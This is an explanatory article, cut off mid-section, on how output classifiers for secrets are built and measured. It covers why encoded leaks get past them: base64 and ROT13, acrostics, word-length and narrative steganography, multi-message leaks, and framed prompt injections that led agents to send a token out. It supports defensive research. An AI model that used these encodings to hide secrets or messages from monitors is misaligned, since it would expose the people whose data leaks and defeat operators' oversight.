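# Classifiers that stop AI systems leaking secrets: how their resistance to encoded leaks is measured, and why a measured rate is not a guarantee

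## What an output classifier for secrets does

An output classifier for secrets is a trained model that checks an AI system's output before the recipient sees it. It scores how likely each output is to reveal something the recipient must not learn, and the system withholds outputs that score too high. The secret may be a password, a client's file, a price limit, or the private instructions that an operator wrote for a chatbot. Operators add this check because language models are unreliable at keeping secrets on their own. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that were given a four-digit secret and told to keep it confidential. Neither version revealed it in answer to 100 harmless questions, but under attack the smaller version revealed it in 14.6% of attempts and the larger in 22.4%.

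### Where operators use such checks

The simplest case is a chatbot with private instructions, called the system prompt. The system prompt comes before the user's first message in the model's input, and the model processes both as one stream of text. An agent is a language model that calls tools such as email or file storage and works through a task over many steps. It often holds the credentials for those tools, so it has more secrets that could leak.

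Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, count output classifiers among the software defences for agents. They note that none of these defences stops somebody who controls the underlying machine, such as a cloud operator, from reading the agent's memory directly. The remedy they survey is the trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a computer whose contents the operating system and the cloud operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets an outside party verify which program is running inside before sending it anything confidential.

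*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this hardware for negotiation. An inventor has to show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In the proposed scheme, the seller's agent discloses the invention to the buyer's agent inside the sealed environment. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either walks away, it deletes the session. Because the hardware is not assumed to be perfect, an invention is safe only if its value is too low for the hardware's suppliers to profit from breaking the seal. The agents can also make mistakes, so the buyer's side has a budget cap and the seller's side has a right of refusal to limit losses from their mistakes.

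Sealed hardware does not control what the agents' output reveals. A language model may write the final agreement, and its clauses can reveal more than either side meant to release, so an output check is still useful. The agents' own discretion looks like a poor substitute. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the seller's agent and used another model to score how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. Simply stating that the agent was inside sealed hardware raised the average score from 0.303 to 0.445, although no such hardware was present. A passing attestation raised it only slightly more, to 0.468, while a failing one lowered it to 0.091.

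### A six-character code and the people who want it

The example used below comes from a contest that Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran and described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. They put a random six-character code of letters and digits in an assistant's system prompt, and the assistant had to help users with ordinary tasks without revealing it. Defending teams could add their own instructions, a filter written in Python and a second language model as a further filter. The organisers also tested each defence on unrelated requests, because an assistant could protect the code by refusing every request but would then be useless. They accepted 44 of 72 defences.

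Each of the code's six positions can hold any of 62 characters (upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits), so there are 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible codes, equivalent to 35.7 bits of information. The contest allowed ten guesses per defence, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 5.7 billion games. Anyone who submits the right code has therefore almost certainly extracted it from the system.

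Any claim about how safe the code is assumes a threat model, which is a description of who is attacking, what they can see and change, and how many tries they have. One possible attacker is a user who wants the code for himself. He writes the requests, reads the replies, and can adjust each request based on the last reply. Contestants could also chat without limit with copies of each defence that held other random codes before they faced the real one, where each chat lost them points.

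A third party can also attack through an innocent user by planting instructions in an email or document and waiting for the assistant to read it. Evertz and colleagues define this attacker as someone who can alter the data in one of the assistant's tools but cannot touch the model or its system prompt, and who wins if the secret appears in a message he can observe. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines the attacker in nearly the same way. To catch this attack, a classifier has to inspect more than replies to the user, because the assistant may send the secret in an email while showing the user an ordinary summary of his inbox.

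A classifier that checks only the final output can miss leaks elsewhere in the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Sensitive data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs and in the final output in 27.2%, so a check on final outputs would have had no leak to catch in the 41.7% of runs that leaked only elsewhere. The paper uses a strict standard, counting needless sharing between two agents of the same system as a leak even if no outsider sees the data.

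### From output to verdict

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a welcome letter to new customers. After the model writes the letter, the system passes it to the classifier, in some designs along with the user's request or the secret itself. The classifier returns a number, say between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold the operator has chosen. If the number is below the threshold, the system releases the letter. Otherwise, it blocks the letter and returns a refusal or nothing.

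A fixed rule can replace the classifier. A matcher holds a copy of the code and searches the output for those six characters. It takes little compute and almost never raises a false alarm, because a random code rarely appears in a text by chance. But it finds only the forms of the code it was built to look for. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compares exact matching with labels based on meaning, using 200 outputs from agent systems. Judged by meaning, 100 of the outputs disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching found 88 of them and missed the other 12 because they paraphrased or compressed the content.

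A small trained text classifier detects leaks from statistical patterns in the text. One of the monitors in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) counts runs of three to five characters, gives more weight to runs that are rare across the collection, and feeds up to 8,192 such features into a logistic regression, which turns their weighted sum into a probability. A model this small can score every message with little computation. If each deployment has a fresh random code, the classifier can't learn the code itself, only how leaking replies tended to look in its training data.

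The most flexible option is a second language model used as a judge. It is given the output and asked, for example, whether a reader would learn the secret from it, and it can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. Judges vary widely in quality. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) used a judge whose threshold had been set on human-labelled examples. It caught 97.8% of leaks from one model and 94.9% from another, and more than 97% of the outputs it flagged were leaks. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) had a judge decide whether a reader could still learn a fact from a redacted text, and had a person answer the same question blind on 102 items. They agreed on 58.8% of the items, but chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement given how often each answered yes, so the judge's answers were almost no use as a measure of what a reader could learn. A judge therefore needs to be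 tested against human readers before anyone relies on it.

To score any of these checks, a tester has to know which outputs really leaked. An easy way to find out is to plant a canary, a fake secret whose appearance in an output proves a leak. The six-character code is a canary if it opens nothing. Alpay and Alpay stress that a test in which the canary never appears does not show that nothing leaked, because an exact search misses paraphrases and correlated hints. Evertz and colleagues defend testing with a fixed string by arguing that a system unable to protect one is unlikely to protect anything subtler.

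### Two kinds of error

The miss rate is the share of leaking outputs that the classifier releases, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. The counts below are invented for illustration and show one classifier's results at three threshold settings on 1,000 test outputs, of which 100 leak the code and 900 do not.

| Threshold | Leaks blocked | Leaks released | Harmless blocked | Harmless released | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
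|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 720 | 2% | 20% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 stops 28 more leaks but also blocks 171 more harmless replies. No threshold improves both columns at once; that requires a better classifier.

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the classifier scores a random leaking output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the three rows of the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.97, yet at the middle threshold the classifier misses one leak in ten. Some papers therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this for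 a detector of attempts to make a model leak its context. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 87.1% of system-prompt leaks with every model tested, so it missed up to 12.9%. Neither the protected content nor the attack templates in this test had appeared in training.

A threshold set on one collection of texts can also behave differently on another. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* set a monitor's threshold to raise false alarms on 5% of honest messages in a filtered sample of 393. On the full, unfiltered stream, the same threshold raised false alarms on 14.06% of honest messages.

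The share of blocked replies that are real leaks also depends on how common leaks are. In the invented test, one output in ten leaks. Suppose that in daily use one in 10,000 does. Out of a million outputs, the middle threshold then stops 90 of the 100 leaks but also blocks about 50,000 harmless replies. Fewer than one blocked reply in 500 is a real leak, although neither error rate has changed. This gives operators a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more missed leaks.

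The attack success rate measures how often attackers end up with the secret. It depends on the model as well as the classifier, since many attempts never produce a leaking output. It also depends on whether one counts attempts or attackers, so a rate is ambiguous without its unit. Suppose the 100 leaking outputs in the table came from 200 attempts, ten each by 20 people. At the middle threshold ten leaks get out, so 5% of attempts succeed. If those ten leaks went to eight different people, 40% of attackers have the code.

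### What the receiver can infer

Whether a text leaks a secret depends on the secret, the recipient and what the recipient already knows. Evertz and colleagues give the example of a social security number, which belongs in a message to the tax office but not in one to an online shop. Many output filters look instead for harmful topics, such as instructions for building a weapon. A classifier can in principle judge such a text from its words alone, because it is dangerous whoever reads it.

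A secret can also leak without appearing in the reply. Suppose a reply reveals only that the second and fifth characters of the code are digits and the rest are letters. That cuts the number of possible codes from 57 billion to 731 million. In a negotiation, a hint of that size may be all the other side wants. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that has to know its company's stock levels to bargain well, but whose message can shift bargaining power by revealing low stock or a pressing deadline. Because the agent needs this data, the control has to act on its outgoing messages.

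A text can still reveal a protected fact after its sensitive words are deleted. In *BodhiPromptShield*, human readers could still learn the fact from 52.9% of texts after Presidio, a widely used redaction tool, had removed the sensitive strings. Even with the best method in that comparison, they could learn it from 23.5%. Both figures are rough because there were only 17 texts per method.

Alpay and Alpay offer a definition that covers such cases. A coin toss selects one of two versions of the confidential input, the system runs on that version, and an observer sees the output. If the observer can identify the version more than half the time, information has leaked, and the excess over one half measures how much. The definition does not require the output to contain the secret's characters, so even a refusal can count as a leak. Debenedetti and colleagues report that some contestants used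 the defences to confirm a candidate code without using any of their ten guesses, because the system could respond differently when the output contained the true code.

A working classifier has to replace this ideal observer with something it can compute. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, model this as a check that decodes the output and then tests whether the result belongs to the protected content. The check examines only the output, so it also flags a secret that the user typed in and the output repeats. It catches paraphrases, translations and encodings only as far as its decoder can undo them, and the recipient may have a decoder that the check lacks.

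## How encoding hides a secret from a check that reads text

The recipient of an encoded secret needs to know only one way to decode it, but the check has to recognise the secret under any decoding the recipient might use, without blocking ordinary messages. Every encoding relies on this difference, whether it scrambles the secret's characters or hides the secret in a story.

Steganography is the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one. In the standard example, from Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to measure this kind of hiding. It compares a receiver who knows the encoding with an equally capable reader who does not. Each attempts the same task with and without the message, and their gain is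 how much the message raises the best score they can reach. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the other reader's.

Suppose the secret is either "oak" or "elm", and both the receiver, who knows the code, and an uninformed reader, who doesn't, have to guess which. Without a message, each is right half the time. An encoded message raises the receiver's accuracy to 100% and leaves the uninformed reader's at 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points. An unencoded "oak" raises both to 100%, so the gap is zero even though the message reveals the secret. The gap therefore measures how much of a leak the uninformed reader misses, and it shrinks if that reader gets better at decoding.

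### Character encodings

A character encoding replaces the secret's characters with others by a fixed rule. One example is base64, which programmers use to send files through systems that accept only text. A computer stores each letter of "oak" as eight bits. Base64 splits the 24 bits into four groups of six and replaces each group with one of 64 characters: upper-case letters, then lower-case letters, digits and two symbols.

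| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | o, a, k |
| Eight bits each | 01101111 01100001 01101011 |
| The same bits in sixes | 011011 110110 000101 101011 |
| As numbers | 27, 54, 5, 43 |
| As base64 characters | b, 2, F, r |

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so "oak" becomes "b2Fr" and the contest's six-character code would become eight characters long. Hexadecimal turns "oak" into "6f616b", and ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turns it into "bnx".

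A matcher that searches for the letters o, a, k finds none of these. It can catch more by decoding the text before it searches. The matcher that Feng and Stiller used for 16-character canaries first deletes everything except letters and digits, so spaces and hyphens between the characters don't hide the secret. If it doesn't find the secret, it tries one round of base64 decoding on strings of at least six characters and searches again. It would catch the contest code in base64 but skip "b2Fr" as too short, and it has no rule for ROT13.

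Searching for "b2Fr", the base64 encoding of "oak", is a poor substitute for decoding. A base64 character can combine bits from two adjacent letters, so a word's encoding depends on where it starts in the text. With one space in front of it, "oak" is encoded as "IG9haw==", which shares no characters with "b2Fr".

A person can't read "b2Fr" but may well notice it, since it is not a word. In a letter full of order numbers, it could be mistaken for an order number. Similarly, a trained classifier can learn that such strings look odd without being able to decode them.

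Some ways of hiding a secret in text leave the sentence looking unchanged on screen. Metere (2026) describes several in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a preprint from the company Enclawed. Invisible characters can sit between visible ones, Cyrillic letters can replace Latin ones of the same shape, and extra spaces between words can stand for bits. A program can remove all of these by converting the text to a standard form, without knowing what they meant.

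### Positional encodings

A positional encoding leaves every word readable and hides the secret in where certain letters fall. In an acrostic, the first letters of the lines spell it out:

> Our team is glad to have you with us.  
> A guide to your new account comes with this letter.  
> Keep it somewhere you can find it.

If a line can begin with any of 26 letters, its first letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Three lines carry 14.1 bits, enough for any three-letter string. The six-character code holds 35.7 bits, so it needs at least eight lines and an agreed way to turn its digits and capitals into first letters. In ordinary English, each line carries somewhat less, because few sentences begin with X or Z.

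A matcher that reads from left to right misses the acrostic. A second rule could collect the first letter of every line, but it would miss a secret hidden in the last letters or in every other sentence. A trained classifier has little to detect, since nearly every run of characters in the text is ordinary English. A person reading for meaning would also miss it. Someone who looked down the left margin would see "oak" at once, but if the secret were a random code, they would see only a jumble of letters.

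Models also find positional encodings that nobody specified. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three models to hide short phrases in ordinary answers under six encoding rules, one of which was to write the phrase in binary digits. Under this rule, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote no strings of zeros and ones, but in 153 of its 400 answers the phrase could be read from the lengths of the words, with odd lengths standing for one digit and even lengths for the other. Each word carried one bit, and a twelve-character phrase took 96 words.

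Hiding a secret in the lengths of words makes the prose awkward. A monitor that was not given the encoding rule scored these answers as more suspicious than harmless ones in 98% of comparisons. The figure was 72% for answers that hid the secret in the words' first letters instead.

### Narrative encodings

A narrative encoding carries the secret in what a text is about or how it is worded. Suppose the sender and receiver share a list of 26 household objects, one for each letter. A lantern stands for O, a bicycle for A and a teapot for K. The sender writes: "Marta lit the lantern, moved the bicycle out of the hall and filled the teapot." The receiver picks out the objects in order and reads "oak". Each object carries 4.7 bits, the same as a line of the acrostic, while a choice between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", carries one bit.

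No rule that rearranges or converts the characters of that sentence will recover the word, so a matcher would need the list. The sentence looks like dull fiction to both a trained classifier and a human reader, and nothing in it is suspicious unless the objects seem forced.

The list is also the weak point, because the model has to get it from somewhere. A user who invents one must put it in the conversation, where a check could find it only if it reads requests as well as replies. Hints need no list. Most readers would guess "oak" from a story about acorns, for example. A person or a capable language model acting as judge could spot the hint if they knew the secret.

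### Disguising the request and disguising the secret

Fiction can also disguise the request. A user might ask for a story in which a character tells a friend that the word is "oak". This is called request framing. Because the request no longer looks like a demand to disclose, the model is more likely to comply, and a check that reads requests is more likely to let it pass. The reply still contains the word "oak", so even the simplest matcher stops it. The story of the lantern and the bicycle gets past the matcher because the secret has changed form.

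Rahman and Kim (2026) measured the effect of framing alone in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent held a fake token and had to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to send the token to an outside address. OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored ten plainly worded kinds of instruction in all 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then tried seven pages that presented the token as a routine part of the task or the outside address as trusted. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across these pages, and for two of them the agent sent the token in all 20 of their trials.

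Deleting the instruction to keep the token confidential raised the success rate of the reframed pages only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. This suggests that the reframing did not work by overcoming the confidentiality instruction. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the planted instruction as part of its task, without weighing whether to disclose the token.

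Other checks could detect attacks that used framing alone. The token went out as plain text in these trials, so a matcher on outgoing messages would have stopped it. A separate model, told what kind of instruction to look for, flagged all 80 test pages and no clean ones. When Rahman and Kim combined the framing with a request to encode the token, the matcher missed every encoded copy.

Some attacks described as encoding owe most of their success to framing. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, used 46 system prompts that seven mostly older models refused to reveal when asked directly. They then asked for the same prompts in four classes of format:

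- character-level changes such as base64;
- structured formats such as those of configuration files;
- symbol systems such as Morse code;
- imitations of logs and network messages.

Asking for the secret in a structured format worked best, often succeeding more than 90% of the time, while asking for character-level changes worked less well. A password in a configuration file is unchanged, so anyone can read it and a matcher can easily find it. The formats that hid the secret least were therefore the ones that most often got models to leak it, which suggests that making the request look like a formatting task helped.

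### Why a trained classifier catches some encodings and misses others

A trained classifier detects leaks by the features that marked them in its training examples. In the small text classifiers described earlier, these features are short runs of characters. If the training examples contained secrets only in plain text and base64, a letter containing "bnx" has few or no features associated with leaks. The rest of the letter resembles the harmless examples, so the total score is low.

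If a classifier gives an encoded leak and a harmless text the same score, no threshold can separate them. The classifier needs new features to tell them apart, which usually means training it on examples of the new encoding.

Base64 is easier to recognise because its appearance depends little on what it encodes. Long strings of it mix capitals, small letters and digits, have no spaces and often end in equals signs. They also use all 64 characters almost equally often, whereas English uses a few letters much more than the rest. Metere measures the resulting unpredictability at up to six bits per base64 character. A classifier trained on enough base64 can therefore flag an encoded secret that wasn't in its training data. It will also flag harmless attachments and session identifiers, because it recognises the encoding rather than the contents.

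A language model used as a judge has learned many encodings in training and can try them, but finding the right one unaided is harder. *Rashid* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 enciphered passages and asked it to identify the language and cipher, then restore the text. Its output overlapped with the originals about as little as random text would, even where it guessed the language correctly. Those were whole passages under unfamiliar ciphers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can decode a single English word in ROT13, a well-known scheme.

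Even a check that has both the secret and the rule can miss the form the secret takes. Tailor and colleagues gave a program the hidden phrase and the rule, and had it search each answer for the phrase. At first it found no binary encodings in Gemini's 400 answers, although Gemini recovered 331 of the phrases when given those answers back. After studying the answers, the researchers added six more ways of reading them, based on word lengths and first letters. These revealed 706 more encodings across all 7,200 answers in the study. Of the 4,821 phrases that models had recovered, 946 were still unexplained. Some of those may be good guesses by the model that read the answers, and others may use patterns that nobody has thought to look for.

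### Leaks spread over many replies

An attacker can extract a secret over several messages. At one character per reply, a six-character code takes six replies. Yes-or-no answers take longer. A well-chosen question halves the number of possible codes, so 36 questions are enough to find the right one among 57 billion.

| What varies | Bits carried | Needed for the six-character code |
|---|---|---|
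| First letter of a line | 4.7 | 8 lines |
| Object from a list of 26 | 4.7 | 8 objects |
| Odd or even word length | 1 | 36 words |
| Yes or no | 1 | 36 replies |
| Message sent or withheld | 1 | 36 occasions |

These are minimums that assume no mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, each carries only about 0.53 bits, and the code takes about 68 answers.

A classifier that scores each reply separately has almost no evidence of a leak here, because "yes" is the same word whether the question was about the code or about opening hours. To recognise the leak, a check would have to read the questions too and keep track of what the answers reveal together. Rahman and Kim list secrets split across several messages as a likely way past their own output check, but they did not test this.

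Metere proposes a running budget for each destination. Every message that looks as if it could carry hidden data uses up some of the budget, which refills slowly. Once the budget runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages. But the scanner that determines how much each message uses mainly detects random-looking text, so a series of plain yes-or-no answers would probably use very little. The method in the last row of the table is even harder to police, and Metere concedes that an agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

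### Leaks that nobody intended

The leaks described so far were deliberate, but a model can also give away a secret when nobody wants it to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story on any subject. None of the stories contained the word, but many gave it away. When the secret was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood.

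The study's headline figure of 79% measures how often a model matched a secret word to the right story, not how often it discovered the word. In each trial, a second copy of the model saw two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 was right in 333 of 420 trials, or 79%, the highest rate of seven models. Naming the word outright was much harder, and with up to 20 guesses per story, the models did so in 45 of 210 trials, or 21%.

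A stronger instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, cut this to 2 in 210, but it did not make the stories neutral. Told to hide "patience", a model wrote about a man smashing plates. In the two-story test, Llama 4's score fell to 27%, well below chance, so a reader who knew about the instruction and always picked the other story would have been right 73% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave away a secret word in a different way, by avoiding its usual setting. Under the same instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse".

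Holtzman and West think the secret influences the many small choices that a story requires, such as where to set it and what the characters do. Short jokes involve few such choices, and readers of them were right only about 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. All the secrets were single English words and all the readers were models, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to a client's file or how well people would do.

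A random code has no theme that could influence a story, but it can still leak through what a model leaves out. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to protect, then made ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers. A model protecting a number tends to leave it out of such lists and to change its other choices in ways that depend on the number. For each model, the researchers trained a small decoder on replies generated with secrets they chose themselves.

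The highest recovery rate across many prompts and several decoders was with Claude Opus 4.6, where a decoder recovered the whole four-digit secret 82% of the time, compared with one in 10,000 by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 44%, and two of the eight models did no better than chance. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, so asking for a welcome letter is probably much safer than asking for a list of numbers.

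With Claude Opus 4.6, a long, emphatic confidentiality instruction made the digits far easier to recover than a terse one did.

An output classifier that looks for the secret has nothing to find in such a list. In a related test, Fairoze and colleagues compared two ways of detecting personal facts stored in an assistant's memory. A judge model that looked for repeated facts in the output detected 8.2% of the facts present. A classifier trained on that assistant's writing detected 14.0% at the same false-alarm rate. Most of the facts were detected by neither, but some had influenced the text without appearing in it.

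### What the model can write and the receiver can read

An encoded leak succeeds only if the model encodes the secret correctly and the receiver can decode it. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode their fake token in six ways. It succeeded every time with five of them, including base64 and ROT13, but failed all ten attempts at base32, which is similar to base64 but uses 32 characters. Sahu and colleagues begin their tests by finding out which formats a model can produce, and an attacker could do the same. An agent that can run code is less limited because it can use a program to do the encoding.

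Encoding a phrase in natural prose is harder than converting a string. In the study by Tailor and colleagues, each model tried to recover phrases it had hidden, using the encoding rule but without being told the phrases. The table lists how many each model recovered out of 400.

| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 |
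| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 |
| Letter substitution | 152 | 286 | 350 |
| First letter of each sentence | 316 | 243 | 395 |
| First letter of every other sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 |

A low number can mean that the writing model failed to hide the phrase or that the reading model failed to find it. GPT-5.4 mini did badly on the last rule largely because 337 of its 400 answers had too few sentences to hold the phrase. Across all models and rules, the search program found 168 phrases that were in the text but that the reading model had missed.

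To test reading separately from writing, Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 answers with phrases hidden in word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On texts containing a plain base64 string, however, each model recovered at least 86 of 87. The models mainly struggled to pick the hidden symbols out of the prose. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols for 72 texts, GPT-5.4 mini decoded every one. A human attacker can write a short program that counts letters without error, so the only real limit on the attack is how well the model can write the encoded text.

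These figures may also overstate how well the models would handle a random code. The hidden phrases were in English, so a reader can repair a damaged one by guessing. When the researchers changed one letter of a hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. A random six-character code can't be repaired this way, and one wrong character makes it useless unless the attacker can ask again and compare the answers.

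A model can also expose the secret while encoding it. Fairoze and colleagues used planted instructions to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit social security number in counts of punctuation marks. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude wrote the number in plain digits while working on the encoding in 69 of its 70 trials, but Gemini never did. A simple matcher reading everything the model wrote would have caught nearly all of Claude's leaks and none of Gemini's.

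## What tests on encoded leaks have found

An output check can stop every leak in the encodings its builders prepared it for, yet miss every leak in a different encoding. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text, have handled new encodings much better. The evidence for probes comes mainly from one research group's laboratory tests.

### Testing on an encoding the classifier has not seen

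Researchers usually train a classifier on a random portion of their examples and test it on the rest. Both portions come from the same sources, so the classifier can score well by recognising the source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates scores in a related task, telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

With a random split, Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

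Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless requests, so a classifier could label those requests correctly just by recognising the dataset. If every email in the collection is harmless, the classifier learns to treat an email's layout as a sign of harmlessness and scores malicious emails too low. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

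Leave-one-encoding-out testing applies the same idea to encoded leaks. With nine encodings, a tester trains the classifier on eight, tests it on the ninth, and repeats this until each encoding has been left out once. The lowest of the nine scores matters as much as the average, because an attacker can pick the encoding. A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 on each of eight encodings and 0.30 on the ninth averages 0.88.

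A test on new encodings is more demanding the more they differ from the ones used in training. Text whose letters are shifted three places along the alphabet is much like ROT13, so if a classifier was trained on such text, a good score on ROT13 would be weak evidence that it can catch acrostics.

### A guard that decodes before it searches

Rules for decoding need the same kind of test. Rahman and Kim ran one with the agent described earlier, which held a fake secret and summarised web pages. Its tools were mock versions that recorded what the agent tried to send but sent nothing. In each trial the agent got a clean page and a page containing planted instructions. The attack counted as a success only if the agent tried to send the secret when given the page with planted instructions but not when given the clean one.

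One study ran 20 trials per encoding on GPT-4o, by now an older model, and compared a plain matcher with a decoding guard. The guard removes separators, decodes base64 and hexadecimal, and reverses backwards text before it searches for the secret. A separate program that could undo every encoding in the test determined which messages had leaked the secret.

| Form of the secret | Leaked, no guard | Leaked, plain matcher | Leaked, decoding guard |
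|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Backwards | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of these six | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 (held out) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Another alphabet shift (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
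| Average of the held-out three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The matcher stopped only the plain-text leaks. The decoding guard stopped all six forms, but Rahman and Kim had written it to reverse those six. Its 0% leak rate confirms that the program works but doesn't show whether it would stop other encodings.

The held-out average of 33.3% makes the guard look better than it was, because two of the three held-out encodings produced no leaks even without a guard. GPT-4o could not write base32 and did not follow the request for one of the two alphabet shifts. The guard missed all 20 secrets leaked in the other shift, ROT13, so its miss rate on held-out leaks was 100%. A new rule would catch ROT13, but testing the improved guard would then require another encoding it had no rule for.

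The separate model that checked incoming pages for planted instructions did better. It flagged all 30 pages with instructions to use a held-out encoding, because the instruction to send the secret was still explicit. Rahman and Kim treat this as a best case because they had told the model what kind of instruction to look for. Restricting the addresses the agent can send to also stops ROT13, because the restriction doesn't depend on what the message contains.

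Without a guard, the attack's success rate depends heavily on how the planted instruction is worded. Rahman and Kim took two of their most successful pages, rewrote each in five ways without changing the method, and tested each version ten times on GPT-4o. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions of one page, averaging 52%, and from 0% to 70% across the versions of the other, averaging 14%. A tester who tried only the weakest version of either page would have measured a success rate of 0%.

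Results also vary by chance. One set of 160 trials produced 64 successes (40.0%) the first time and 51 (31.9%) when it was repeated with nothing changed.

The experiment also leaves out conditions that would matter in use. The agent made a single decision per trial, so an attacker could not split the secret across messages or try again after a block. It used only one secret, a distinctive string, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. A passphrase made of common words would be a harder test.

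### Trained text classifiers on unfamiliar encodings

A trained classifier might recognise encodings for which nobody has written a rule. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIRAGE* with nine encodings, including a Caesar cipher, hexadecimal, acrostics, choices between synonyms, and narrative paraphrase. They asked open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, either to answer a harmless question or to encode a string and add it to the answer. They then ran leave-one-encoding-out tests on the results, in which a classifier is tested on an encoding left out of its training.

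One of the classifiers was DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that researchers often train to classify text. Its AUC averaged 0.846 over the nine held-out encodings. Its lowest AUC was 0.295, on a phonetic encoding called homophonic substitution.

An AUC of 0.295 is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. The classifier scored a random leaking text above a random harmless one in only 29.5% of comparisons. The features it had learned from the other eight encodings tended to make leaking texts in this one look safer than harmless texts. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.705 on this encoding, but would lower it from 0.986 to 0.014 on secrets hidden in word lengths. An operator who doesn't know which encoding an attacker will use can't know when to reverse the scores.

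Revankar and colleagues' summary compares the 0.295 with average scores for their activation probe, which exaggerates the difference. The table compares average and worst results separately, all for texts written by Qwen-7B, a model from Alibaba.

| Check | Average AUC | Worst AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted counts of words or characters | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-7B reading the finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
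| Activation probe on Qwen-7B | 0.997 | 0.983 |

The weak spots of text classifiers are hard to predict. Qwen-7B scored 0.084 on word lengths, the encoding on which DeBERTa did well. The monitor that Tailor and colleagues tested also detected word lengths easily. A simpler check, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, reached only 0.518.

### How an activation probe works

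A language model processes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, every layer computes a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen-7B). These numbers are the model's internal state, and they reflect what the model is doing as well as the words it has produced so far.

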